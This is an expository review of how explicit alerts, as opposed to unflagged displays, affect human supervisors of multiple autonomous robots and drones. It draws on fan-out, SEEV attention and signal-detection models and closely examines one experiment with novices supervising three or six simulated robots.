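# Explicit alerts versus unflagged displays for supervising autonomous systems: effects on operator attention and monitoring performance

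## What a supervisor watches and what an alert adds

In supervisory control, a person watches machines that mostly run themselves, such as farm robots, delivery drones or driverless cars, and steps in when one goes wrong. The supervisor is often far from the machines and knows only what a screen shows. The screen's designer must choose whether to mark a failure with an added signal or leave the supervisor to spot it among everything else on display.

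*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) used two versions of a screen in an experiment with novices, most of them students. Both versions ran on a laptop and showed a map beside a list with a row for each of six robots. The robots moved slowly along snake-shaped routes, the way a mowing robot or a survey drone covers ground. When a robot veered off its route at an angle of 15 degrees, one version showed an orange icon with an exclamation mark in that robot's row. In the other version, the only evidence was the robot's marker drifting away from its line on the map. If nobody stepped in within six seconds, the robot either returned to its route on its own or stopped.

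The orange icon is an alert, a signal added to the display to mark a particular machine as needing attention. An alert can also be a colour, a sound or a message. An unflagged display has no such signal. The failure is still visible, since the robot has left its line, but nothing marks it. "Supervisor" and "operator" both mean the person watching. A failure is any departure from intended behaviour that the supervisor ought to notice. Failures vary in severity. A robot off its route is in a degraded state and may recover, while one that has stopped needs a person to get it moving again.

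Whether an alert works depends on what it is meant to achieve. The orange icon can draw the supervisor's eyes to the list almost at once and get the stray robot noticed and steered back sooner, but it can also leave the supervisor with no idea where the other five robots are. Knowing what all the machines are doing and what they will do next is called situation awareness, and much of the worry about alerts is that supervisors will lose it. Attentional tunnelling is the extreme case, in which someone stays on one task or one part of the display so long that they miss important events elsewhere.

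### From one robot to several

A driver steering a car has no attention to spare for a second car. A robot that can run alone for a while gives its operator free time, and *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) reports that people tend to use this time to take on more robots. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (2024) gives lower labour costs and more goals reached in less time as the usual reasons for putting one person in charge of several machines.

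Regulators are adjusting to the same shift. The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, notes that the rule has no pilot, only a supervisor who makes sure the automation does its job. According to the training company Pilot Institute, the proposal's "operations supervisor" does not deal with the aircraft directly; a "flight coordinator" does, and may monitor several drones at once. For questions about alerts, the flight coordinator is therefore the relevant supervisor. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* records that a draft of the rule went to the White House's regulatory reviewers in July 2026.

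How many robots can one person look after? The standard first answer is a quantity called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below some acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back up. (They prefer to speak of interaction "effort", because nobody can see when a user starts thinking about a robot.) Then

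fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot runs well on its own for 40 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, fan-out is 40/20 + 1, or three robots. While the first robot runs on its own, the supervisor can help the second and then the third, and get back to the first just as it needs help again.

The "+ 1" counts the robot the supervisor is interacting with, and applies only if that robot keeps working during the interaction. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead divide activity time by interaction time, where activity time is neglect time plus any part of the interaction the robot spends working. A car moves the whole time its driver steers, so both formulas give the same fan-out. A factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up, so with the same 40 seconds of neglect time and 20 seconds of interaction time, its fan-out is two.

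Olsen and Wood also had a problem measuring neglect time, and it matters more for alerts. They first let a simulated robot run until it got stuck, but this gave figures that were too high, because real users stepped in earlier when they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to manage. A robot can be doing useful work while somebody watches it anxiously, and that watching uses attention that the simple formula treats as available.

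The formula also leaves out robots that need help and do not get it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add that waiting time to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the number of robots in the example drops from three to 40/(20 + 20) + 1, or two. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of wait. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another, during an interaction while the operator works out what to do (which they count as part of interaction time), or because the operator has not realised that anything is wrong.

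They measured these waits with twelve people who each supervised four simulated military drones, under one of four levels of computer assistance. Counting the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the assistance. The 36 per cent came from the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it. The longest wait came from failing to notice a problem, which averaged 264 seconds, against 82 for interaction and 35 for queueing. With only three people per level of assistance, the exact percentages should not carry much weight. The experimenters also logged "did not notice" whenever a problem was open and the operator was doing nothing else, so a person who had seen the problem and was silently thinking about it would be counted too. Still, the gap between 264 and 35 seconds is wide enough to allow for a lot of error of this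 kind.

This unnoticed wait is the part of the sum that an alert can shorten. Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways of choosing which robot to serve next, using the example of a guard with many security cameras. The system can show each camera in turn, but a quick intruder can get past. It can show all the pictures and let the guard search, which takes more effort as the number of pictures grows. Or it can bring up the picture with the most movement, which on a windy night may show only trees moving in a car park. An alert works in this last way, so it is only as good as the rule that triggers it. Even a good alert saves the guard only the search. The guard still has to work out what is happening in the picture, and Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this may take longer when a machine has chosen it, because the guard does not know why.

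Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, similarly distinguish maps and timelines, which inform operators implicitly about what needs doing, from warning systems, which alert them explicitly. In their search-and-rescue simulation, a yellow message flagged robots that needed help, but scores were still best with four to six robots and fell with eight.

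Some researchers think the number of vehicles is the wrong thing to worry about. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had pilots supervise simulated drones from the delivery company Wing, with a target of 25 to 30 in the air in one session and 80 to 100 in another. They found no significant difference in overall workload and concluded that the old theory is wrong. That conclusion seems too strong, given that the data for the busiest condition come from about six pilots. The result may not even conflict with the formula. Wing's drones handle most surprises themselves, so their neglect time is very long, and the pilots spent most of their looking time on the display of nearby crewed aircraft. The amount they had to notice therefore did not grow in proportion to the number of drones.

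### Between the failure and the repair

When a robot leaves its route, the supervisor has to look at the problem, recognise it as a problem, decide what to do, and do it before the robot is back on course. An alert acts most directly on the early steps, but experimenters often measure only at the end. The table shows which steps the usual measures cover.

| Step | Usual measure | What the measure can hide |
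|---|---|---|
| The eyes reach the failure | Time to first fixation | Whether the person understood what was there |
| The supervisor recognises it | Hit rate | How long recognition took |
| The supervisor decides | Seldom measured alone; part of reaction time | Whether a delay was doubt or deliberate waiting |
| The supervisor acts | Reaction time; failures resolved | Which earlier step caused a delay |
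| (Throughout) The supervisor keeps track of the rest | Questions about the other systems | Anything the questions leave out |

A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot, as recorded by an eye tracker. Researchers choose what counts as a pause. In *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights* (Wu and Feit, 2025), participants watched four simulated delivery drones, and a fixation required the gaze to stay within 25 pixels for 50 milliseconds. Time to first fixation is the delay between an event and the first fixation on the part of the screen that shows it. *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks* (Wu and Feit, 2024), an earlier paper apparently on the same experiment, reports a delay of about one second when a yellow highlight marked the problem.

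The alert's location matters. Wu and Feit put their yellow highlight on the faulty reading, so anyone who looked at the alert was also looking at the failure. Bahodi and colleagues put their orange icon in the side list, away from the map, so a supervisor could fixate on it and never see the robot leave its line.

Operators can look at a warning without recognizing it. In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, Li, Li and Lyu (2025) sorted the warnings that controllers missed by the level of situation awareness at which detection failed, and found a different gaze pattern for each type of failure. A controller who never looked at a warning needs a different remedy from one who looked but did not take it in, and a hit rate does not distinguish between the two.

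The terms "hit," "miss" and "false alarm" can describe either the alert system or the supervisor, so it must be clear which one is meant. The system has a hit when it signals a real failure, a miss when it gives no signal during a failure, and a false alarm when it signals without a failure. The supervisor has a hit when they report a real failure, a miss when they overlook one, and a false alarm when they report one that never happened. The two results can differ because a supervisor may catch a failure that the system misses, or ignore a correct alert. Compliance means acting when an alert appears, and reliance means assuming that all is well when there is no alert.

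Reaction times from the two studies are not directly comparable. In the drone task, the time ended when participants pressed the space bar to show they had noticed a problem. In Bahodi and colleagues' study, it ended only when participants had resolved the robot's problem by selecting the robot in a list and clicking a point on its planned route. Counts of resolved failures can also mislead. The robots sometimes corrected themselves after six seconds, so a larger share could recover unaided if a supervisor was slow or had decided to trust them.

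Researchers commonly measure situation awareness by pausing the task and asking the operator questions about it. Wu and Feit stopped the simulation at irregular moments and asked for readings such as a drone's altitude. Adams and colleagues asked pilots which nearby aircraft looked the most erratic, and whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. A person could do well on one set of questions and badly on the other, because the pilots' questions test understanding and prediction rather than memory for numbers. Bahodi and colleagues drew their evidence about lost overview from what participants told them after the task, and asked no such questions during it.

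Workload is not part of this chain. Many studies measure it with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a task was. A lower rating may be welcome, but it does not show that anyone caught more failures.

### What "no alert" means

Every experiment on alerts needs a comparison condition, but "no alert" and "no warning" refer to quite different conditions in different studies.

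The cleanest unflagged condition has no warnings for a whole session, so people know they must search and settle into doing it. Comparing it with a session that has alerts measures the combined effect of the alerts and any change of habit that comes with them.

In their "low support" condition, Bahodi and colleagues removed the orange icon for a robot off its route, but the description of the screen mentions no change to the red triangle for a stopped robot. If the triangle stayed, then comparing how quickly people rescued stopped robots compares two displays that both had alerts, and only the figures for straying robots test an unflagged display. Participants were also told before each round whether warnings would appear, so they knew when not to wait for an orange icon.

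Wu and Feit's participants could not know whether the interface would highlight a critical situation. Each of them met 64 such situations, and the interface highlighted 33 in yellow. In the other 31, the alert was withheld while a reading stayed in its danger range for 15 seconds. If participants had started to wait for the highlight, they would search less, and part of the apparent benefit of alerts would come from that reduced searching. A highlight that fails half the time could also have the opposite effect, because it gives people a good reason to keep scanning. Comparing highlighted and unhighlighted situations is not enough to separate these two effects.

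Unflagged failures also differ in how visible they are. On a map with three robots, a person can see at a glance that one has left its drawn line. In the drone task, the icons did not change when something went wrong, and the sign of trouble was a value beneath one of them, such as a battery figure below 10 per cent, among 32 readings on the screen. An alert can therefore add far more in the drone task than on the robot map.

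## What theories of attention and detection predict

How much an alert adds depends on how likely the supervisor was to look in the right place without it. The best-known model of where people look while monitoring machines is SEEV, short for salience, effort, expectancy and value. It grew out of research on pilots. Wickens, Goh and colleagues, in *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, had 12 of them fly a simulator while watching for other aircraft, and fitted a model of this kind to their eye movements. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, later built SEEV into NASA software that simulates a pilot. In words, their equation is

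attraction of an area = (w₁ × salience) − (w₂ × effort) + (w₃ × expectancy) + (w₄ × value)

An area can be a gauge, a window or one robot's row in a list. The weights set how much each property counts. Gore and colleagues call the result a probability, but the sum can exceed 1, so it is easier to treat it as a score. The higher an area's score relative to the others, the more often the operator looks at it.

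Salience is how strongly an event catches the eye, and it is the term that an alert changes most directly. Gore and colleagues assign salience to events, so a display is salient only while it shows an alert. They score a change as 1 if nothing gets brighter, 2 if something does, 3 if it also moves, and 4 if it flashes. A robot marker drifting off its line would score about 1. An orange icon appearing in a list would probably score 2, and a flashing one 4.

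A high score does not guarantee that the operator will look. *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2011) tested a related model on people trying to detect alerts. The model correctly predicted how misses and response times would change with the alert's distance from the centre of gaze, colour similarity and the amount of moving clutter. Six robots crossing a map are moving clutter, so an icon beside them has more competition for the operator's attention than the same icon on a still screen.

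Effort is the only term that makes a look less likely. The NASA software calculates it as the angle between where the operator is looking and the next place to look, divided by 90 degrees and capped at 1. A laptop screen spans perhaps 30 degrees, so looking from the map to the list takes at most a third of the maximum effort. Across a wall of monitors, effort could reach the maximum, and the operator would rarely look at an unflagged failure on the far side.

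Expectancy is how often the operator expects something new in a place. Modellers estimate it from how often things change there, not counting steady change. A pilot in a controlled descent expects the altimeter to keep falling at the same rate, so has little reason to keep checking it. A robot moving along its planned line is similarly predictable, so the model predicts few looks at the place where an unflagged failure would appear. Alerts may make this worse over time. If every failure so far has come with an icon in the list, the supervisor learns to expect news from the list and has less reason to search the map.

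Value is the importance of a task multiplied by the relevance of the area to that task. Bao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Supervisors' Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*, gave 14 students four fan-speed gauges to watch, with importance ratings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Catching a fault earned points equal to the gauge's rating. In each fault, the speed was too high for one second, and no alert marked it. The students caught 12, 23, 67 and 89 per cent of the faults, from the least to the most important gauge. They gave the least important gauge 6 per cent of their fixations and the most important 51 per cent. An alert could therefore improve detection a great deal on the least important gauge but very little on the most important one. The extra catches on the least important gauge would probably be worth little, since each earned only 0.1 points.

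Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, note that SEEV can also serve as a standard for where people ought to look, and that experts come closer to it than less skilled operators. Seldom looking at a quiet robot is usually good practice, but the supervisor may then miss the rare occasion when that robot strays, or notice it late.

### From scanning to noticing

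SEEV describes routine scanning, and its extension N-SEEV (N for "noticing") adds an event and estimates how long the eyes take to reach it. Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues (*N-SEEV*, 2009) express this time as the number of eye movements before the first fixation on the event. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, 2009) assumed two fixations a second and counted an event as missed if the simulated eye had not landed on it within 7.5 seconds, or 15 fixations. They ran the model a thousand times for each situation to get a predicted miss rate.

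The researchers checked the model's predictions against 25 simulator studies in which something unexpected happened to pilots, such as an aircraft straying onto the runway or a warning light coming on. On average, the pilots missed 32 per cent of these events. The model's six predictions all came within 14 percentage points of the pilots' results, and four came within seven. The correlation was .73, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because with only six points a correlation that size turns up by chance about one time in ten, and the researchers kept the 7.5-second limit partly because it gave the best fit to these same data. The scanning part of the model has stronger support. It accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in how pilots of light aircraft divided their looking time, and 75 per cent in a Boeing 747 simulator. In *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual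 Workspaces*, Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2017) recommend using models of this kind to narrow down the possible layouts of a display, and that limited use seems appropriate given the evidence.

In the pooled pilot data, pilots missed 50 per cent of events outside the window when the event was a complete surprise, but 23 per cent when an earlier failure had put them on guard. Part of that gap probably arose because more of the surprise studies used a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the route ahead as a path for the pilot to follow. Pilots who had this display missed 55 per cent of surprising outside events, against 33 per cent for those without it. A panel of alerts could hold a supervisor's gaze in a similar way. Surprise made no difference for events inside the cockpit, where pilots missed 41 per cent either way. The researchers had not expected this and attributed it to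 other differences between the studies.

A head-up display puts flight information in the pilot's forward view, which reduces eye movement. Yet pilots using one missed 36 per cent of outside events, compared with 27 per cent for pilots without one. Moving an alert from a side list onto the map might similarly save the supervisor a glance but make other things on the map harder to see.

The model also suggests that a second robot's failure is easiest to miss after an alert, while the supervisor is repairing the first. In one cockpit simulation, which involved no real pilots, a modelled pilot who had to monitor a display of nearby traffic missed 52 per cent of surprising outside events. When the researchers narrowed the simulated field of view to imitate a pilot absorbed in an engine failure, the figure rose to 83 per cent. *Discrete task switching in overload* also reports that people tend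 to stay with their current task. Across 25 estimates from laboratory studies, they did so about 60 per cent of the time when they could have switched.

### A scanning example

Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor checks robots in strict rotation and spends 1.5 seconds on each. A round of six robots then takes nine seconds. If a robot strays for six seconds before correcting itself or stopping, the supervisor has a two in three chance of looking at it in time. With three robots, a round takes only 4.5 seconds, so the supervisor always sees the deviation. With twelve, a round takes 18 seconds and the chance drops to one in three.

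A perfect alert can help only with deviations the supervisor would otherwise miss. The supervisor would miss none with three robots, a third with six and two thirds with twelve, so alerts should help more when there are more robots to watch.

The example depends heavily on the 1.5-second figure. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria give 0.4 seconds as the shortest practical look at one area, but *Executive Control*, a chapter of Wickens and McCarley's textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, reports that pilots lost more than a second when switching between the subtasks of supervising two simulated drones. If each robot took under a second, the supervisor could check all six in time, and an alert would not improve detection. At 0.4 seconds each, checking the 32 readings on Wu and Feit's drone display takes about 13 seconds, so a tireless person doing nothing else could just about have caught every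 15-second fault without a highlight.

Nobody scans in strict rotation. If the supervisor instead picks a robot at random every 1.5 seconds, there are four looks in six seconds, and the chance of seeing the stray robot is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52 per cent, with six robots. With three robots it is 80 per cent, so under random scanning an alert could help even with the small team. The supervisor may also see the robot too late to correct it. If steering it back takes three seconds, the supervisor must spot it within the first three, and even under strict rotation the chances fall to one in three with six robots and two in three with three.

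The benefit of alerts cannot keep growing with the size of the team, because the supervisor eventually runs out of time for repairs. In the search-and-rescue simulation that Crandall and colleagues used, the yellow message also warned in the last minute when a robot was in danger of being left in the building, yet the number of robots lost still rose steadily as teams grew from two robots to eight. Operators could have scored better by leaving some of the eight robots idle, but only three of the 16 did so. The message identified which robot needed help, but it could not stop operators from sending in too many.

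### Signals, noise and rare failures

So far the alert has always been right. Signal detection theory, which the psychologists David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book, deals with detectors that make mistakes. It applies equally to an alert system and to a person. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the detector separates failures from normal running. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the detector needs before it responds. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

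d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An alert system with 95 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 3.3, which is very good, and a c of zero, meaning that it leans neither towards sounding nor towards staying silent.

Most of an alert system's alerts may be false even if it flags 95 per cent of real failures and only 5 per cent of checks where nothing is wrong. Suppose there is a real failure in 1 per cent of checks. In 10,000 checks, the system flags 95 of the 100 failures, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 checks without a failure. Of its 590 alerts, 95 are true, or about 16 per cent.

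Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and only a better detector reduces both. At the same sensitivity, raising the threshold until half of the alerts are true lowers the hit rate from 95 to about 81 per cent, so nearly one failure in five occurs without an alert.

The rarity of failures also limits what experiments can show about trust in alerts. Researchers cannot keep volunteers waiting for hours, so they make failures more common. If one check in ten involved a failure, 68 per cent of the original system's alerts would be true, instead of 16 per cent. People who follow alerts in the laboratory may therefore be responding to much more trustworthy alerts than they would get at work.

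Detection theory distinguishes two ways an alert can raise a supervisor's hit rate. It can help them tell failures from normal running, or it can make them readier to report a failure. Research on computer aids for finding rare cancers shows why the distinction matters. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people made more false alarms when the computer had marked something incorrectly than when it had marked nothing. *The message matters* also reports more false alarms when the computer's prompt indicated a cancer. An experiment on robot supervision that counts only the failures caught cannot separate the two effects.

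### Compliance and reliance

Supervisors respond to an alert system in two ways, by acting on its alerts (compliance) and by trusting the absence of an alert (reliance). In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students judge items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning indicator. The students adjusted only partly to the quality of the warnings and kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment, especially when the warning was part of the information they were judging. Meyer saw signs of two separate kinds of trust in these results, and later developed the idea into a theory of compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

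In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are true, and reliance on how often there is no failure when there is no alert. In the example above, only 16 per cent of alerts are true. Of the 9,410 checks without an alert, all but five are free of failures, or 99.95 per cent. A sensible supervisor would therefore doubt any single alert and worry little when there was none.

A supervisor may be right to check an alert even when it is probably false. The system produces about five false alarms for each true one, so checking every alert is still worthwhile if missing a failure does more than about five times as much harm as a wasted check. A failure that would leave a robot stopped in a field until someone fetches it easily meets that condition. Checking every alert is less worthwhile if each wasted check takes the supervisor away from a robot that is really in trouble.

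People may not make these calculations. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the cues whether their reliability was high or low. Other experiments suggest that false alarms can reduce reliance as well as compliance.

*A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* defines compliance as people being more likely to take a necessary action with a warning system than without one, and "reactance" as their being less likely to. It also describes "spillover", in which people take the necessary action although no warning has appeared. Supervisors who have alerts might, for instance, spend the time they save on watching the map more closely and so catch more unflagged failures, whereas reliance on the alerts would make them catch fewer.

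### When alerts raise overall detection

Four quantities decide whether a supervisor catches more failures with alerts than without them. Let s be the share of failures that the system flags, f the share of flagged failures that the supervisor detects, and u the share of unflagged failures that the supervisor detects while working with alerts. Let n be the share detected on a display that has no alerts at all. Flagged failures contribute s·f to the total and the rest contribute (1 − s)·u, so

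detection with alerts = s·f + (1 − s)·u

Alerts help if this is greater than n. Provided that f is greater than u, that happens when

s > (n − u) / (f − u)

Suppose that supervisors detect 95 per cent of flagged failures, 30 per cent of unflagged ones, and 70 per cent when there are no alerts. Alerts then improve overall detection only if the system flags more than (.70 − .30) / (.95 − .30), or about 62 per cent, of failures. A system that flags half of them would lower overall detection from 70 to 62.5 per cent, even though its users would see the alerts catching failures. A system that flags 95 per cent would raise overall detection to about 92 per cent.

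Changing u, with f still at .95 and n at .70, moves the break-even point a long way.

| Unflagged failures detected (u) | Share of failures the system must flag |
|---|---|
| .70 (no loss of vigilance) | any |
| .50 | .44 |
| .30 | .62 |
| .10 | .71 |
| 0 (complete reliance) | .74 |

In the bottom row, even supervisors who never caught an unflagged failure would catch more failures overall with alerts, as long as the system flagged about three quarters of them. This is more reassuring than most writing about over-reliance would lead one to expect, but it holds only while people still respond to the alerts. If false alarms reduce f below n, and u is no higher than n, alerts don't improve detection at any value of s. Alerts also have little room to improve detection when the supervisor can easily watch three robots unaided, because n is already close to 1.

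The formula also gives all failures equal weight. Suppose a system flags 90 per cent of failures, supervisors detect none of the rest, and f and n stay as before. Overall detection rises from 70 to 85.5 per cent. But designers write alerts for the failures they can foresee, and the unforeseen ones may be worse. If an unflagged failure does five times as much damage as a flagged one, the total damage from missed failures is about 30 per cent higher with the alerts.

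The theories do not predict how far u falls below n, which is the most important number. SEEV explains why u would fall, since people look less where they expect nothing new, and reliance is a name for the same tendency. The pilot data allow a very rough guess at the size of the drop. Pilots detected 77 per cent of outside events when already on guard and 50 per cent when taken by surprise. If n is .77, u is .50 and f is .95, alerts would need to flag 60 per cent of failures. But the surprised pilots had not been relying on an alert system, and the highway display accounts for some of the difference.

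Improving the system is also likely to change u. As the system flags more failures, supervisors have less reason to search for others, so u may fall as s rises. This fall may be gradual, over months of work in which nothing goes wrong. The formula does not account for situation awareness either.

Measuring the drop requires observing people both without alerts and with alerts that sometimes miss a failure. Bahodi and colleagues' sessions provide evidence about f and n but not u, because the orange icon appeared whenever a robot strayed, so there were no unflagged deviations. Wu and Feit withheld some highlights, so their study provides evidence about f and u. If a system flags half of all failures, and f and n are as in the example, alerts raise overall detection only if people still catch more than 45 per cent of the unflagged failures.

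## Explicit warnings tested on novice supervisors of simulated robots

Bahodi and colleagues measured how much correct alerts, with no missed failures, add to what people can see for themselves. They ran the six-robot screen with and without its orange warnings, then repeated the comparison with three robots. Few studies compare alerts with an unflagged display so directly.

### The task

Each participant did four rounds of two and a half minutes, one for each combination of three or six robots with or without warnings. The order varied from person to person, so that practice would not favour one version. The team recruited 22 people aged 19 to 28, mostly students at the university. Ten had some experience with autonomous robots, mainly vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. One person chose to watch the robots and never help them, so the analysis covers the other 21.

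Every five seconds, the program picked a robot at random and sent it off its route, allowing up to 30 deviations in a round. The rate was the same for both team sizes, so each robot in the small team strayed about twice as often as each robot in the large one. Doubling the team gave the supervisor more robots to check without adding repairs. This isolates the effect of searching, but in a real fleet twice as many robots would usually mean twice as many failures.

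Bahodi and colleagues chose three robots as the easy condition because they took the fan-out model to mean that one person can reasonably monitor about three. The model's formula gives no fixed number, so it is safer to treat the two conditions as a smaller and a larger team.

Participants played for points, and the screen showed their running score. A robot on its route earned 10 points a second, a straying robot earned 5 and a stopped robot earned nothing. Each correction took one click in the side list and another on the map, which matters a good deal for interpreting the reaction times.

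### Results for six robots and for three

Warnings improved nearly every measure the program recorded when participants supervised six robots, but clearly improved only reaction time when they supervised three. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if warnings had no effect, corrected for comparing the four conditions in pairs.

| Average change with warnings | Six robots | Three robots |
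|---|---|---|
| Full stops | 1.5 fewer (p = .016) | 0.5 fewer (p = 1.0) |
| Time to correct a straying robot | 2.1 s shorter (p < .001) | 1.0 s shorter (p = .020) |
| Total time off route | 19.7 s shorter (p = .004) | 8.7 s shorter (p = .53) |
| Total time stopped | 3.3 s shorter (p = .028) | 0.7 s shorter (p = 1.0) |
| Share of deviations in which the robot recovered unaided | 13 percentage points lower (p = .001) | 1.6 points lower (p = 1.0) |
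| Score | 172 points higher (p < .001) | 61 points higher (p = .36) |

Bahodi and colleagues corrected for the six possible pairs of conditions within each measure, but not for testing nine measures. Under a strict correction for all nine, the faster reactions with six robots would remain statistically significant, but the drop in full stops and the faster reactions with three robots would not.

It is fairly certain that warnings reduced total time off route, but the estimate of how much is also imprecise. The average saving of about 20 seconds has a standard error of almost 15, although the rank-based test indicates that most participants improved. The average also fits poorly with the reaction times. If a round had 20 or more deviations and warnings saved 2.1 seconds on each, the total should have fallen by more than 40 seconds.

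With warnings, the number of robots hardly mattered. The average number of full stops was the same for six robots as for three, and reaction times differed by only 0.2 seconds. Without warnings, each correction took 1.2 seconds longer with six robots than with three (p = .003). This fits the scanning example, because the extra robots added only searching, and the alerts removed the need to search.

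Warnings may help more with larger teams, but Bahodi and colleagues did not test this directly for the performance measures. A significant result with six robots and a non-significant one with three does not establish it, since a study of 21 people could easily have missed a small benefit with three robots. A rough calculation from their standard errors, treating the two estimates as independent, puts the gap between 2.1 and 1.0 seconds at just under two standard errors, which is suggestive. For the share of robots that recovered unaided, the gap is nearly four standard errors, so the larger team almost certainly benefited more on that measure.

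The gain of 172 points is only about 2 per cent of the 9,000 that six robots would earn in a round if they never strayed. But the scoring was lenient, because a straying robot still earned half its points and a stopped one needed only two clicks to restart. A farmer who has to walk across a field to each stopped robot would save a lot of walking with 1.5 fewer stops in two and a half minutes.

These results also give rough values for the quantities in the detection formula. With six robots and no warnings, the median share of deviations in which the robot recovered unaided was 18 per cent, and the median number of full stops was two, so supervisors caught about 75 per cent of deviations in time. With warnings, both medians were zero, so supervisors caught nearly all deviations in time. With three robots and no warnings, they probably caught around 95 per cent.

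If people who had come to depend on imperfect alerts caught only half of the unflagged deviations, the system would have to flag more than half of all deviations to be worth having with six robots, and more than 90 per cent with three. The experiment cannot show how far people's own detection would fall, but imperfect alerts could clearly help much less with three robots than with six.

### What the saved seconds consisted of

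Reaction time ended when the participant had corrected the robot, so it included more than the time taken to notice the problem. Without warnings, participants had to spot the stray robot on the map, find its row in the list, select it and return to the map to click on the route. With warnings, the orange icon appeared in the row they had to select, so they did not have to search the map or the list. Both searches take longer with six robots than with three.

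Some of the 2.1 seconds is therefore due to how the controls worked. If participants could have clicked on the robot itself, the unflagged display would probably have done better. Four participants complained that correcting a robot took too many steps, and suggested dragging it back to its route on the map.

The average reaction time also understates the benefit of the warnings because it excludes responses that took longer than the six-second limit. Most of these slow responses came from the rounds with six robots and no warnings, so the typical delay in noticing a deviation in those rounds was probably longer than the reported average.

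The full stops are odd too. With six robots and no warnings, the median number of stops was two, but the median total time stopped was only 0.4 seconds, or about a fifth of a second per stop. That is too short for anyone to notice a stopped robot, select it and click on its route. Either some participants were already correcting a robot when it stopped, or the program failed to count the time for robots that nobody rescued. In the first case, a full stop would often mean that the supervisor had seen the failure but responded slightly too late.

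The red triangle for a stopped robot probably stayed in the "no warning" rounds, since the screenshot's caption mentions only the orange icon as missing. The discussion is less clear, because it describes the list as signalling both straying and stopped robots in two of the four conditions. If the triangle did stay, that would help explain why the time taken to rescue a stopped robot did not differ reliably between any two conditions. However, there were so few stops that a real difference could have gone undetected.

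The paper also doesn't explain what replaced the orange icon. A blue tick marked a robot that was behaving normally. If the tick stayed in place while a robot wandered off, the list wrongly showed that robot as normal, and the experiment compared a correct signal with a wrong one. The harm was probably limited, because the experimenters had told participants to use only the map in those rounds.

### Did supervisors fixate on the alerts?

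Bahodi and colleagues report in their abstract that users are more likely to fixate on alerts when the system shows them explicitly. Their evidence is what participants told them, mainly in interviews after the last round. They did not use an eye tracker, so "fixate" here can only mean that people concentrated on the alerts.

More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One started by watching the robots but soon realised that "it was much easier to just watch for the warning signs". But six people preferred the map even when the list showed warnings, and one of the others found the list redundant and was annoyed at having to use it.

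These accounts are believable, since they fit the faster reactions and the participants had no obvious reason to invent them. But they describe a strategy, which is a poor guide to how long someone looks at each part of a screen. A person who says they ignored the map may still have glanced at it every few seconds. Everyone also had to look at the list to select a robot, with or without warnings, so an eye tracker would have recorded many fixations there in every round. It would be useful to measure how much more people looked at the list when it contained alerts, and how much less they looked at the robots that were running normally.

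Watching the list was also a good strategy for the students. Every deviation produced an icon in the row they needed, and the score rewarded quick corrections. Continuing to scan the map would have taken effort and added almost nothing to their scores.

### The lost overview

Bahodi and colleagues worry most about situation awareness. In their discussion, they write that participants who watched the list reported losing their overview of the remaining robots, but in their results they describe only one person who lost sight of the other robots. This happened because the person dealt with each warning at once and then returned to the list to find that another robot had strayed. A different participant said they sometimes took a little longer to notice things but still had an overview. Two thirds of the group found none of the conditions unmanageable.

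One clear case and a general impression are weak evidence, and the experiment did not test situation awareness. The paper's literature review gives a reason for caution about the usual test. In an earlier study, air traffic controllers objected to questions about particular events because they think of their awareness as a whole picture. That objection is fair for controllers, who have years of practice at building such a picture. But the students were watching six dots on a map, and freezing the screen to ask where the other five robots were would have been easy and informative.

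*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) combined the two missing measures in a comparison of an augmented-reality display and a mobile display that carried the same information. The experimenters froze the task to ask participants about the robot and the surroundings, and recorded eye movements throughout. The study was not about alerts, but using both measures in a study of alerts would show whether supervisors who look less at the map know less about it.

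A simpler test would be to leave out the icon for one deviation near the end of a round. If participants with warnings took much longer to find the deviating robot than participants who had never had warnings, the loss of overview would have measurably worsened their monitoring.

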